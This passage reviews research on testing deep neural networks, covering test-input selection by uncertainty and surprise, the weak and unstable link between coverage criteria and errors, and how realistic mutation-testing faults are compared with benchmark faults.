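Feng and colleagues also used DeepGini to choose adversarial images for retraining. After they added the top 10% of the images to the training data, average accuracy on other adversarial images was 96%, compared with 83% to 85% when they chose images by coverage. But they didn't compare DeepGini with random selection.

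Weiss and Tonella compared DeepGini and distance surprise with random selection and found that they had a small advantage. On Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images, retraining on randomly chosen images raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2%. Choosing images with DeepGini raised it a further 1.3 percentage points, and distance surprise a further 1.4. On the other test sets, both methods beat random selection by less than one point. Most of the improvement came from having more labelled data, regardless of which inputs people labelled.

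The best method also depends on the data distribution, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*. They proposed choosing familiar inputs that the model is uncertain about and choosing unfamiliar inputs at random, and reported accuracy improvements of up to 30%. In the 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, this method improved classifiers by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for *k*-multisection coverage and 3.6 for DeepGini.

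Distance surprise, the best method for finding errors in that study, was the worst for retraining classifiers. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 points, mainly because of drops of 23 and 28 points on Android apps from later years. The network had misclassified nearly all of those apps that the method chose. Retraining on such a one-sided sample can easily make the network worse at what it already does well.

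Random choice gave the best estimates of accuracy for classifiers, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The average error was 36 points for DeepGini and 73 for distance surprise, because both are designed to pick inputs that the network gets wrong. Methods designed for estimating accuracy also did worse than random choice. However, Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy directly from the chosen inputs, without weighting them. This is unfair to methods that oversample likely errors and then correct for it by giving those inputs less weight.

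### Confident errors

Uncertainty scores rank confident errors last, which is their main weakness. Suppose a digit classifier has never seen a crossed seven and reads one as a 2 with a probability of 0.99. Its DeepGini score is about 0.02, which puts the image near the bottom of the list, among thousands of correct answers. If the classifier misreads every crossed seven this way, people could label the top 2,000 images without finding any of these errors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a network can give a wrong class a high probability, but point out that DeepGini still found errors faster than coverage did.

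A high APFD doesn't rule out this problem, since a few errors at the very bottom of the ranking barely change the average. These errors may be the most important to find, because a system that requests help when the network's confidence is low would not request it for them.

Uncertainty scores can also waste labels on inputs that the network is uncertain about but gets right. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that researchers had tested promising methods only in simple scenarios. Test data with many uncertain but correct answers would be a harder test.

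*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) proposes ranking inputs by how much a network's predictions change between copies saved at different points in training. An input whose predicted class keeps changing probably lies near a decision boundary, even if the final network is confident about it. The paper reports that this method finds errors earlier and ranks fewer uncertain but correct predictions near the top. But it still ranks an input low if every saved copy makes the same mistake, such as classifying a crossed seven as a 2.

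Surprise can catch some confident errors, because an input may produce unusual activations even when the network's confidence is high. It misses errors whose activations look normal for the wrong class. Choosing some of the inputs to label at random is a simple safeguard. This will find fewer errors per label, but a confident error has the same chance of being included as any other input, and the random sample also gives an estimate of accuracy.

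## Do tests with higher coverage find more errors?

Coverage criteria rest on the assumption that test suites with higher coverage expose more errors. Several groups have tested this assumption since 2019. Most found that the link was weak or inconsistent, and sometimes negative, for criteria that count neurons. Surprise coverage has done better, but mostly in experiments where the errors came from adversarial examples.

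### Why testers expect a link

For ordinary software, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* traces the expectation that higher coverage finds more errors to two ideas. The first is that inputs that run the same part of a program tend to fail or pass together, so one test reveals a lot about that part. The second is that covering many parts takes varied inputs. For example, if a line of code always divides by zero, any test that runs the line will crash, but a test suite that never runs it can't find the bug.

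An image of a 4 and its adversarial copy can activate many of the same neurons even though a neural network classifies only one of the images correctly. Testing one input that activates a neuron is therefore little evidence of whether the network classifies other inputs that activate it correctly. More varied inputs also don't necessarily activate more neurons.

### How suite size alone creates a correlation

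Larger test suites score higher on most coverage criteria, and they also contain more errors, simply because they have more inputs. In an invented example, a criterion has 100 targets and each input has a 1% chance of covering any given target. The network gets 10% of inputs wrong, whatever they cover. For *n* inputs,

expected coverage = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Inputs | Expected coverage | Expected errors | Errors per input |
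|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 10 | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 20 | 10% |
| 400 | 98% | 40 | 10% |

Ranking the four test suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by errors, so the rank correlation is 1. Yet coverage has nothing to do with errors in this example. If every suite had 100 inputs, coverage would vary only by chance and would not predict the number of errors.

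Some early evidence for coverage criteria lacked a comparison with ordinary images. When Ma and colleagues introduced their criteria, they added adversarial images to an ordinary test set and took the rise in coverage as support for them. Chen, Yan and colleagues made the comparison in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020). On ResNet-20, 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs reached a *k*-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs raised it to 64.5%. The network classifies about 91% of ordinary photographs correctly, so the larger rise was clearly not a sign of errors.

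### Test suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues then compared test suites of the same size, using nine pairs of networks and datasets: six image classifiers, two steering networks and a speech recogniser. For each attack and each size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), they built 500 test suites that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. For the image classifiers, Spearman's correlation between neuron coverage and the share of mispredictions was between −0.36 and 0.26, where −1 means the two rankings of the suites are opposite and 1 means they are identical.

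The team later revised the paper as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They used ten pairs of networks and datasets and, for each attack, 500 test suites of 800 inputs. They varied the share of errors from 0% to 70% and included all the classes in every test suite for a classifier. The table shows the revised results for C&W, an attack that searches for a small change to an input that makes the network's output wrong.

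| Network and dataset | Neuron coverage | *k*-multisection coverage | Likelihood surprise coverage | Distance surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.05 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 0.08 | −0.82 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | −0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.03 | −0.75 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.58 | −0.95 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
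| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.16 | −0.51 | 0.51 | −0.49 |

Neuron coverage was almost useless as an indicator of errors. *k*-multisection coverage was worse, because test suites with more errors covered fewer sections. Yan and colleagues explain that the activations of mispredicted inputs cluster near the ends of each neuron's range and leave other sections empty. Sign-sign coverage, one of the condition-decision criteria, also correlated negatively with errors (−0.54) in a smaller experiment on VGG-16.

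Surprise coverage did much better. With a few exceptions, such as distance surprise on CIFAR-100, it rose with the share of errors.

However, these numbers are not very stable. On LeNet-5 with MNIST, the 2020 version reports correlations of 0.13 to 0.58 for *k*-multisection coverage, depending on the attack. The revised version reports −0.85 to −0.97 for the same design, dataset and number of sections. In 2020 the team wrote its own code for the criterion. For the revision, it used code from the criterion's inventors and changed how it built the test suites. Either change might explain the reversal, but a result that can change sign is a poor basis for choosing a criterion.

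The choice of datasets also favored surprise coverage. The 2020 version included two ImageNet classifiers, for which the correlation between surprise coverage and errors stayed between −0.10 and 0.17 in the mixed test suites. The revised version left out ImageNet. Chen and colleagues suggest that surprise works less well on complex datasets because it depends on the predicted class, which is wrong more often on those datasets.

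### Errors or adversarial noise?

Most of the errors in these experiments came from attacks. LeNet-5 mispredicts only about 128 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, but a test suite in the revised study could contain up to 560 errors. The correctly classified inputs were all ordinary images. A criterion could therefore correlate strongly with errors just by responding to the attack's noise, even if it couldn't distinguish a noisy image that fools the network from an equally noisy one that doesn't.

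Results for different attacks suggest that invalid test images affect the correlation between coverage and errors. On AlexNet, the correlation for boundary coverage was 0.80 with images altered by FGSM and −0.34 with images altered by C&W. FGSM does not minimise the change it makes to an image, so its images are more likely to push neurons outside the range of activations seen in training. Yan and colleagues warn that some of these images may be irrelevant to the task, which would make the positive correlation meaningless. Invalid images can produce a positive correlation on their own, because an image that no longer shows a recognisable object can raise coverage and also count as an error when the network's answer is compared with the original label.

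The type of image alteration can reverse the result for a single network. On one steering network in the revised study, neuron coverage correlated with errors at 0.65 when the images had dark patches and at −0.76 when they had different lighting. On a second version of that network, both correlations were positive. Yan and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with errors more strongly for steering networks than for classifiers, but the change of sign makes this finding hard to use in practice.

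Surprise coverage has a similar problem with its upper limit, which the tester sets to exclude irrelevant inputs. In the main experiments, the team set the limit at the highest surprise of any test input, so it excluded nothing. In the 2020 version, the team also tried a limit that excluded the most surprising 10% of inputs. The table shows, for C&W images, how this stricter limit changed the correlation between likelihood surprise coverage and the share of adversarial inputs.

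| Network and dataset | No inputs excluded | Most surprising 10% excluded |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.91 | −0.21 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | −0.86 |

This is probably because adversarial inputs are almost the only ones to reach the highest buckets. When no inputs are excluded, a test suite with more adversarial inputs fills more buckets. The lower limit excludes many of those inputs, so such a suite has fewer left to fill the remaining buckets. A tester who sets the limit to exclude irrelevant images, as the criterion's designers intended, could get a score that falls as errors increase. Testers still have no reliable guide to setting the limit.

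### Errors on natural inputs

In the 2020 version, Chen and colleagues also built test suites from natural inputs alone. For suites of 1,000 inputs, 45 of the 61 correlations between coverage and the share of errors were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and 3 were negative. None was higher than 0.20, and surprise coverage did no better than the other criteria.

They attribute this to the small number of natural errors, which leaves little difference between test suites. That is a reasonable explanation for LeNet-5, since most random test suites of 1,000 digits would contain between 6 and 20 errors. It is less convincing for their VGG-19 classifier, which gets about 35% of ImageNet photographs wrong. Random selection is more likely to be the problem there, because it would give nearly all test suites of 1,000 photographs an error rate between 32% and 38%. A real link between coverage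 and errors could be hard to detect in such a narrow range. A better test would use suites of natural inputs with error rates deliberately spread from, say, 10% to 60%.

Guo and colleagues report that *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found no significant correlation between neuron-based criteria and the misprediction rate on natural inputs. The paper attributes the success of high-coverage test suites mainly to the adversarial search that produced them. Yan and colleagues call the study preliminary because it used only two datasets.

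*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* found no link on natural inputs between a test suite's coverage and the number of distinct faults it exposes, which can differ from the number of mispredictions it contains.

The best independent support for surprise coverage comes from a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which examined errors on inputs similar to the training data and on inputs from other distributions. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, surprise coverage indicated natural errors better than the neuron-based criteria did. This fits the finding in the original work on surprise adequacy that classifiers are less accurate on more surprising test images. But this result is only a comparison between criteria, so surprise coverage could still be a weak guide to errors.

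### Coverage as a target for generating tests

Coverage might help a program search for errors even if it is a poor measure of a finished test suite. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by modifying two attacks, PGD and C&W. They added a term that rewards more even activations across the neurons of a layer, which raises neuron coverage, and varied its weight from 0 to 100,000. Using six MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and two steering networks, they generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each.

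For each network, attack and coverage threshold, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images on which the attack succeeded. Of the 64 combinations, only 2 had a strong positive correlation, 33 had a negative one, and 8 had no value to report. As the weight rose from 0 to 1, the average success rate fell from 65% to 53%, and at a weight of 100,000 it was 35%.

This is good evidence against adding neuron coverage to an attack, but weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of test quality. The program can change each image only slightly, and that change has to both fool the network and activate more neurons. Adding almost any second goal, including a useful one, would probably lower the success rate.

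The threshold also had a large effect. Both strong positive correlations came from C&W images on a digit classifier with ten layers:

| Threshold for neuron coverage | Correlation with attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.04 |

A researcher who had tried only one threshold could have concluded that coverage helps, that it hurts or that it makes no difference.

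Harel-Canada and colleagues also used two automatic image-quality scores to check whether the generated images looked natural. Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 results, and only one result showed a strong link in the other direction. Raising coverage also tended to push the network's answers towards certain classes. Images of some classes activate more neurons than others, so a program rewarded for coverage can increase it by producing many images that the network assigns to those classes.

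### Coverage guidance against gradient attacks

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020) compared the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter with PGD and found that PGD exposed more errors. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with more networks and added FGSM and EuroSAT, a dataset of higher-resolution satellite images. Their classifiers ranged from LeNet-1, with about 3,000 parameters, to VGG-16, with 34 million.

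The gradient attacks again had significantly higher misprediction rates (*p* < 0.001; chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 1,000 times). To test whether geometric changes such as rotation were lowering DeepHunter's misprediction rate, Yang and colleagues compared a version limited to changes like noise and brightness with one limited to changes like rotation and blurring. The two versions did not differ significantly.

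Gradient attacks are therefore the better choice for a tester who wants as many mispredictions as possible. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage. DeepHunter alters images at random and uses coverage to decide which ones to keep, whereas PGD calculates which changes will increase the network's error. PGD would probably beat random changes with or without coverage guidance. Researchers need to run the same fuzzer with and without coverage to measure what it contributes. Guo and colleagues list 36 studies that counted the inputs, or the error-revealing inputs, that a coverage-guided generator produced, but only 8 that examined the effect of the coverage guidance. In one favourable case, *TensorFuzz* found numerical errors that a random search without coverage missed.

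Yang and colleagues found that retraining a network on images from gradient attacks did not make it more accurate on images from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool. On average, it became slightly but significantly less accurate. This was true even for the version of DeepHunter that made only pixel changes. The two approaches therefore seem to expose different errors, so a tester could benefit from using both. But DeepHunter's random changes might explain this even without coverage guidance.

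### Does higher coverage lead to better networks?

Developers can also use tests to improve a network. The 2020 study added mispredicted images to the training data in stages, choosing images that raised coverage each time, and retrained the network on each larger dataset. Coverage rose at every stage, but the retrained networks did not steadily improve.

Yang and colleagues confirmed this and added a more direct test. They retrained some networks on mispredicted images that raised coverage and others on mispredicted images that didn't. If coverage identifies more valuable tests, the images that raised it should have produced better networks. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures of how well they resisted attacks, with *p*-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A small benefit could have gone undetected, but these results give developers no reason to do the extra computation.

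In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied 100 networks: 25 trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and three retrained versions of each, one for each of three attacks. Their robustness measures included the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's answer, and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly the output can react to a change in the input.

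Neuron coverage had weak negative correlations with the CLEVER score (−0.16 to −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive link between coverage and robustness was a weak one for strong-activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

In this part of the study, Dong and colleagues measured coverage with the same test suite for every network trained on a dataset, although the study's title can suggest otherwise. If the MNIST test images activate 60% of the neurons in one network and 40% in another, the difference comes from the networks, not the tests. The correlations therefore can't show whether one test suite is better than another.

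For each retrained network, Dong and colleagues also compared the coverage gained by adding adversarial images with the change in robustness. They found no positive correlation for any criterion, and the only significant correlation was negative. They suggest that retraining, unlike fixing a bug, can produce a rather different network that is not guaranteed to be more robust.

### Fairness, metamorphic relations and reinforcement learning

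Guo and colleagues also summarise studies of whether coverage is related to fairness. Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared coverage with measures of fairness between groups and between similar individuals, and found no strong positive correlation. When they applied methods for reducing bias, coverage changed inconsistently. Du and colleagues (2024) varied training settings and bias in the labels, and found only weak correlations between test adequacy and fairness. These results are unsurprising, because the definition of neuron coverage doesn't refer to sex, age or any other attribute that matters for fairness.

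Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often a network violates metamorphic relations, which doesn't require labels or, depending on the relation, adversarial attacks. Some coverage criteria correlated with the violation rate, but the correlations did not hold when the researchers changed the size of the test suite, the relation or the dataset.

Results for reinforcement learning conflict. According to Guo and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that higher coverage went with lower rewards. Low rewards mean that the program performed badly, so this result supports using coverage to find errors. But Yang and colleagues cite a study by Trujillo and colleagues that found neuron coverage ineffective for testing reinforcement learning networks.

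### Neuron coverage as a sign of missing classes

Neuron coverage had its best result when compared with the number of classes in a test suite. Yan and colleagues built test suites of 800 inputs, all with the same share of errors, that included anywhere from a tenth of the classes to all of them. The table shows how closely coverage followed that number in the revised study, again for C&W.

| Network and dataset | Neuron coverage | Top-*k* coverage | Boundary coverage | Likelihood surprise coverage |
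|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −0.36 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.90 | −0.75 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.93 | −0.61 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Neuron coverage and top-*k* coverage closely followed the number of classes in a test suite, while surprise coverage, the better indicator of errors, did not. Different classes activate different neurons, so a test suite with no 7s will leave some neurons inactive. The exact figures make this relationship look stronger than it is, because Yan and colleagues used the median coverage of 100 test suites at each of ten class counts, which removes the differences between suites with the same number of classes.

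Coverage levels off once most of the classes are present. This may help explain why *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* found no correlation between coverage and the diversity of natural test suites. That paper measured diversity by differences in image features, which can be large even between images of one class. Neuron coverage apparently reflects a big gap in a test suite, such as a missing class, but not finer differences. Pei and colleagues did find that adding neuron coverage to *DeepXplore*'s objective made the generated images more varied, though they studied altered images.

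An easier way to check for missing classes is to count the classes the network predicts. Some predictions will be wrong, but a test suite of 800 images with no predicted 7s almost certainly lacks 7s. Neuron coverage would be more useful if it could reveal missing kinds of input that have no class of their own, such as crossed sevens.

The number of classes also affects the link between coverage and errors. When test suites included only a tenth of the classes, neuron coverage did correlate with the share of errors, at 0.63 to 0.94 for C&W in the results Yan and colleagues print. If every image shows a 4, those the network misclassifies as a 9 are likely to activate neurons that ordinary 4s don't. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest using neuron coverage to guide test generation, one class at a time. In a trial on LeNet-5, this guidance produced more errors when the 200 seeds came from fewer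 classes. The trial had no search without coverage for comparison, so it does not show that coverage helped. Also, a tester who already knows that every image shows a 4 can recognise any other answer as an error without measuring coverage.

### What coverage would be for

One reply to these studies is that they judge coverage by the wrong standard. Kim and colleagues made a similar point in their critique of NLC, arguing that coverage need not rise whenever tests find more errors. Even for ordinary software, the link between coverage and test effectiveness is modest. Yan and colleagues cite a study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found only a low to moderate correlation between the two among test suites of equal size. Harel-Canada and colleagues compare their own findings to this result. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they do not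 call it useless.

The reply is partly right. Programmers use code coverage mainly to find code that no test has run, and code that tests have run may still be wrong. Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage, and neither needs to correlate strongly with the number of errors.

Coverage of a network is useful in the same way only if the tester can learn from a gap what the test suite is missing. Knowing that neuron 212 was never active isn't enough, because the tester may not know what activates the neuron or whether any valid input can. Input distribution coverage comes closer, since its decoder can turn a missing combination of features into an image the tester can look at. Researchers could evaluate other criteria for this purpose by removing one kind of input, such as night scenes, from a test suite and replacing it with more of the others. If a criterion is useful,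 coverage would fall, and the tester could work out from the uncovered targets that night scenes are missing.

This more modest purpose would not justify using coverage to choose which altered images a fuzzer keeps or to decide when to stop testing, because both uses depend on a link between coverage and errors.

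## Do planted faults stand in for developers' real faults?

Most studies of coverage counted mispredictions, many of them on images altered by an attack. Developers also need to know whether their tests would reveal a mistake in the data, code or settings, but collections of such mistakes are small. Mutation testing makes up for the shortage by planting faults on purpose, which creates faulty versions called mutants. The mutation score is usually the share of mutants that the test suite can distinguish from the original.

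In ordinary software, a mutant might subtract where the original adds. Real bugs are often more complicated, so mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, a hypothesis that tests sensitive enough to detect simple faults will also detect complex ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites support for it from Java projects and production code at Google. The hypothesis needs separate evidence for neural networks, because their faults arise in different ways.

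### Faults planted before or after training

| Tool | When it plants faults | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMutation (2018) | Before or after training | Wrong labels, missing data, a removed layer |
| DeepMutation++ (2019) | After training | Noise in the weights, a blocked neuron, two swapped neurons |
| DeepCrime (2021) | Before training | Wrong labels, fewer rounds of training, an unsuitable learning rate |

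Changing a trained network takes seconds, while planting a fault before training requires a new training run. But some changes to trained networks, such as swapping two neurons, are mistakes developers rarely make. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) state in *DeepMutation* that they designed their changes only to measure the quality of tests, not to simulate human faults. DeepCrime's 24 types of change, called mutation operators, by contrast come from studies of real faults.

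A large test suite can detect almost any mutant if a single wrong answer is enough. Ma and colleagues therefore count classes. They use only tests that the original network gets right, and a mutant counts as detected for a class if it misclassifies at least one test from that class:

mutation score = (number of detected classes, added up over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

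Suppose a test suite of digits has two mutants to detect. One misclassifies some 4s and 9s, and the other misclassifies a single 7. The score is (2 + 1) / (2 × 10) = 15%.

### Why detection needs statistics

Two networks trained with the same code and data usually differ slightly, because training involves random choices. Many mutation operators also make random choices. In *MUFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) tested a DeepMutation++ operator that inverts neurons' activations. When they applied it twice to the same digit classifier, the accuracies of the two mutants differed by 44 percentage points. When they applied it to two separately trained copies of the classifier, the difference was 63 points. A mutation score based on one mutant of each kind could therefore change a lot if the tester repeated the experiment.

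According to Ahmed and Makedonski's *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026), Jahangirova and Tonella showed in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems* (2020) that a single training run can't reliably show whether tests detect a mutant, and that an operator's settings strongly affect the result. Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing several trained copies statistically.

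DeepCrime trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and measures the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test suite. It counts the mutant as detected if the difference in accuracy between the two groups is statistically significant and large enough compared with the spread within each group.

DeepCrime calculates a separate score for each operator, using the training data as a reference. Suppose the operator adds noise to a share of the training images. If the training data reveals the fault when at least 30% of the images are noisy, but the test suite reveals it only when at least 50% are, the score is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.71.

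### When more tests undo a detection

Adding tests can make DeepCrime stop counting a mutant as detected. Suppose the originals average 95% accuracy on 100 images and the mutants 92%, with 20 networks in each group and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in each. The *p*-value is about 0.003, so the mutant counts as detected. The tester then adds 100 harder images, on which the fault makes no difference but accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Over all 200 images, the gap falls to 1.5 points while the standard deviation stays at 3, so the *p*-value rises to about 0.12 and the mutant no longer counts as detected.

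*New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a digit classifier trained with a changed batch size (the number of examples processed between weight updates). DeepCrime's rule detected the mutant with 800 test images but not with 900. The paper suggests that images every network gets right could cause this, but such images alone would not, because they shrink the gap and the spread in the same proportion. The added images must bring in chance variation of their own.

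Their proposed rule examines each test input separately, using Fisher's exact test. Suppose 17 of 20 originals classify an image correctly, but only 11 of 20 mutants do. If the fault made no difference, the 28 correct answers would be spread over the 40 networks by chance, and the probability of exactly this split would be

(20 choose 17) × (20 choose 11) / (40 choose 28) = 0.034

The *p*-value is the total probability of all splits that are no more likely than this one. It is 0.082, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the image does not detect the mutant. With 18 correct originals instead of 17, the *p*-value would be 0.031 and the image would detect it. A test suite detects a mutant if at least one of its images does, so adding images can't undo a detection.

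However, the new rule could produce many false detections. If originals and mutants both classify an image correctly half the time, Fisher's test will still show a significant difference in about 2% of cases. A test suite with 200 such images would very probably "detect" a mutant whose fault had no effect. Kim and colleagues also let the tester require several detecting inputs, which would help. Their experiments so far show the problem the rule is meant to solve, but they have not yet tested the rule itself.

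### Which mistakes developers make

The taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues was one of the sources for DeepCrime's operators. Its online sources were 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow about TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three popular libraries for building networks. At least two people labelled each item, and only 149 items turned out to describe a fault specific to deep learning. The 20 interviews added 226 mentions of faults. The final taxonomy has 92 detailed types in five groups:

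| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | Too many layers, an unsuitable activation function |
| Tensors and inputs | An array of numbers with the wrong shape or format |
| Training | Too little data, wrong labels, an unsuitable learning rate |
| GPU usage | Failure to divide work between graphics processors |
| API | Calling a library's functions incorrectly |

The interviews contributed 27 of the 92 fault types, and four times as many mentions of training faults as the online sources did. Interviewees mentioned a lack of training data 14 times, but it never appeared in the GitHub and Stack Overflow items. Wrong array shapes appeared 21 times online and only 5 times in interviews. This makes sense because programmers can get help with an error message on a question site, but they can't get more training data there. A collection of faults taken only from online sources will therefore contain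 too few of the problems that developers mention in interviews.

For 13 of the 15 fault categories in the follow-up survey, at least half of the developers said they had encountered such faults. This confirms that the faults occur, but it doesn't show how often.

### How real are the benchmark faults?

Researchers need faulty networks with known fixes to check whether mutants resemble real faults. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five public collections. The figures below come from the version of October 2026. Of 490 faults, 305 were suitable for analysis. The others included duplicates, general programming errors and faults whose source was no longer available. Two researchers independently checked four conditions for each fault:

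- the faulty code matches the code in the original report;
- the fix matches the one in the report;
- the training data match those in the report;
- the training data are realistic, for example an established dataset instead of random numbers.

| Benchmark | Faults analysed | Meet all four conditions | DeepCrime can imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 11 | 19 |
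| DeepFD | 36 | 2 | 19 |
| Defects4ML | 68 | 29 | 23 |
| SFData | 142 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 305 | 47 (15%) | 62 (20%) |

One DeepFD fault comes from a programmer's post about a digit classifier that was only 10% accurate. The accepted answer identified a likely typo that had rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, and correcting it raised accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's fix also changes two activation functions and the batch size, which nobody had suggested. In a DeepLocalize case, the original data were missing, so the benchmark's creators took a list of correct answers from the post, arranged it in eight columns and used it as training data. Jahangirova and colleagues remark that building faults this way is not very different from planting them by hand.

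The 15% figure is low partly because of SFData, which contains only faults in array shapes. Such faults usually crash the program whatever data it uses, so realistic data hardly matter. Jahangirova and colleagues dropped the two data conditions for SFData, which left 90 faults to reproduce. They ran the faulty and fixed versions 20 times each and reproduced 49 of the faults, 46 of them consistently. For nine of the 29 Defects4ML faults, the faulty and fixed versions did not differ significantly in performance. DeepCrime would not count such faults as detected, although developers had reported them.

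The 20% in the last column is low partly because DeepCrime works only with Keras, which rules out TFBugs2018, and has no operator for array shapes. The missing shape operator matters little for judging test suites, since the resulting crash is obvious without carefully chosen tests. In the other three benchmarks, DeepCrime's operators can imitate 43% of the faults, but this would often require combining operators, which the tool doesn't do. In the full set of 305, about 38% of the faults involve more than one change.

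### Do mutants behave like real faults?

Ahmed and colleagues compared mutants with 86 faults: 25 from DeepFD, 18 from DeepLocalize, 24 from Defects4ML and 19 from CleanML, a collection of flawed datasets. They excluded crashes and tasks other than classification. They treated the fixed version of each network as the original and planted faults in it with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++. They trained the originals, the faulty versions and the DeepCrime mutants five times each. For every test input, they calculated a detection probability, which is the share of the five comparisons in which the original was right and the faulty network or mutant was wrong.

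If *m* is an input's detection probability for the mutant and *f* its probability for the real fault, the two measures of realism are

coupling = (sum of the smaller of *m* and *f* over all inputs) / (sum of *m*)

overlap = (sum of the smaller of *m* and *f*) / (sum of the larger of *m* and *f*)

Suppose three images detect the mutant with probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the fault with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 1. Taking the smaller probability for each image gives a total of 1.4. Coupling is 1.4/1.6 = 0.88, because images that detect the mutant mostly detect the fault too. Overlap is only 1.4/2.6 = 0.54, because the third image detects the fault but not the mutant.

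Ahmed and colleagues ran DeepMutation++ both with its default settings and with settings that change between 1% and 100% of the neurons or weights. The table shows the number of faults, out of 86, for which each approach had the highest median.

| | DeepCrime | DeepMutation++, default | DeepMutation++, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest median coupling | 56 | 9 | 21 |
| Highest median overlap | 64 | 1 | 21 |

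These counts treat ties as wins for DeepCrime, but statistical tests that don't depend on how ties are counted also clearly favoured it (*p* < 0.001 in every comparison with DeepMutation++). Most of DeepCrime's operators showed the advantage, so it isn't due to a few unusually good ones.

DeepCrime is more realistic than DeepMutation++, but that is a low standard. Most DeepCrime operators had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, but their median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. If a mutant and a real fault each caused errors on 100 images, an overlap of 0.2 would mean they shared about 33 of those images. For CleanML's data faults, no tool reached an overlap of 0.4. This is a serious gap, because the developers interviewed for the taxonomy often complained about their data.

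Coupling can also be high when a mutant and a real fault have nothing in common. If the fault makes the network wrong on almost every image, almost any image that detects the mutant will also detect the fault. Overlap is therefore the better measure of resemblance. But its maximum in practice is unknown, because two separately trained copies of the same faulty network would not make exactly the same errors. Comparing such copies would show how far a value of 0.2 is below that maximum.

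The choice of faults probably helped DeepCrime, because its operators come from studies of Stack Overflow and GitHub, which also supplied the faults in three of the four collections. Many of the 86 faults are also less real than the term "real faults" suggests. Only 2 DeepFD faults and 11 DeepLocalize faults met all four conditions in the benchmark study, so at least 30 of the 43 faults that Ahmed and colleagues took from these collections did not meet them all. CleanML has no definitive corrected datasets, so Ahmed and colleagues used whichever cleaning method gave the best performance and added a network of their own.

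### What a high mutation score means

A high score shows that a test suite contains inputs on which networks damaged in certain ways perform worse than undamaged ones. A low score can be more useful, because the tester can see which planted faults the tests missed. If the suite can't detect a network trained with half of the 7s removed from its data, the tester knows to add more 7s, which they couldn't learn from an uncovered neuron.

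But the tests may detect a mutant through inputs unrelated to what the test suite is missing. Suppose neither the training data nor the tests contain crossed sevens. Planting wrong labels or a poor learning rate would still lower accuracy on the other digits, so the tests could detect every mutant and score 100% while the network misreads every crossed seven.

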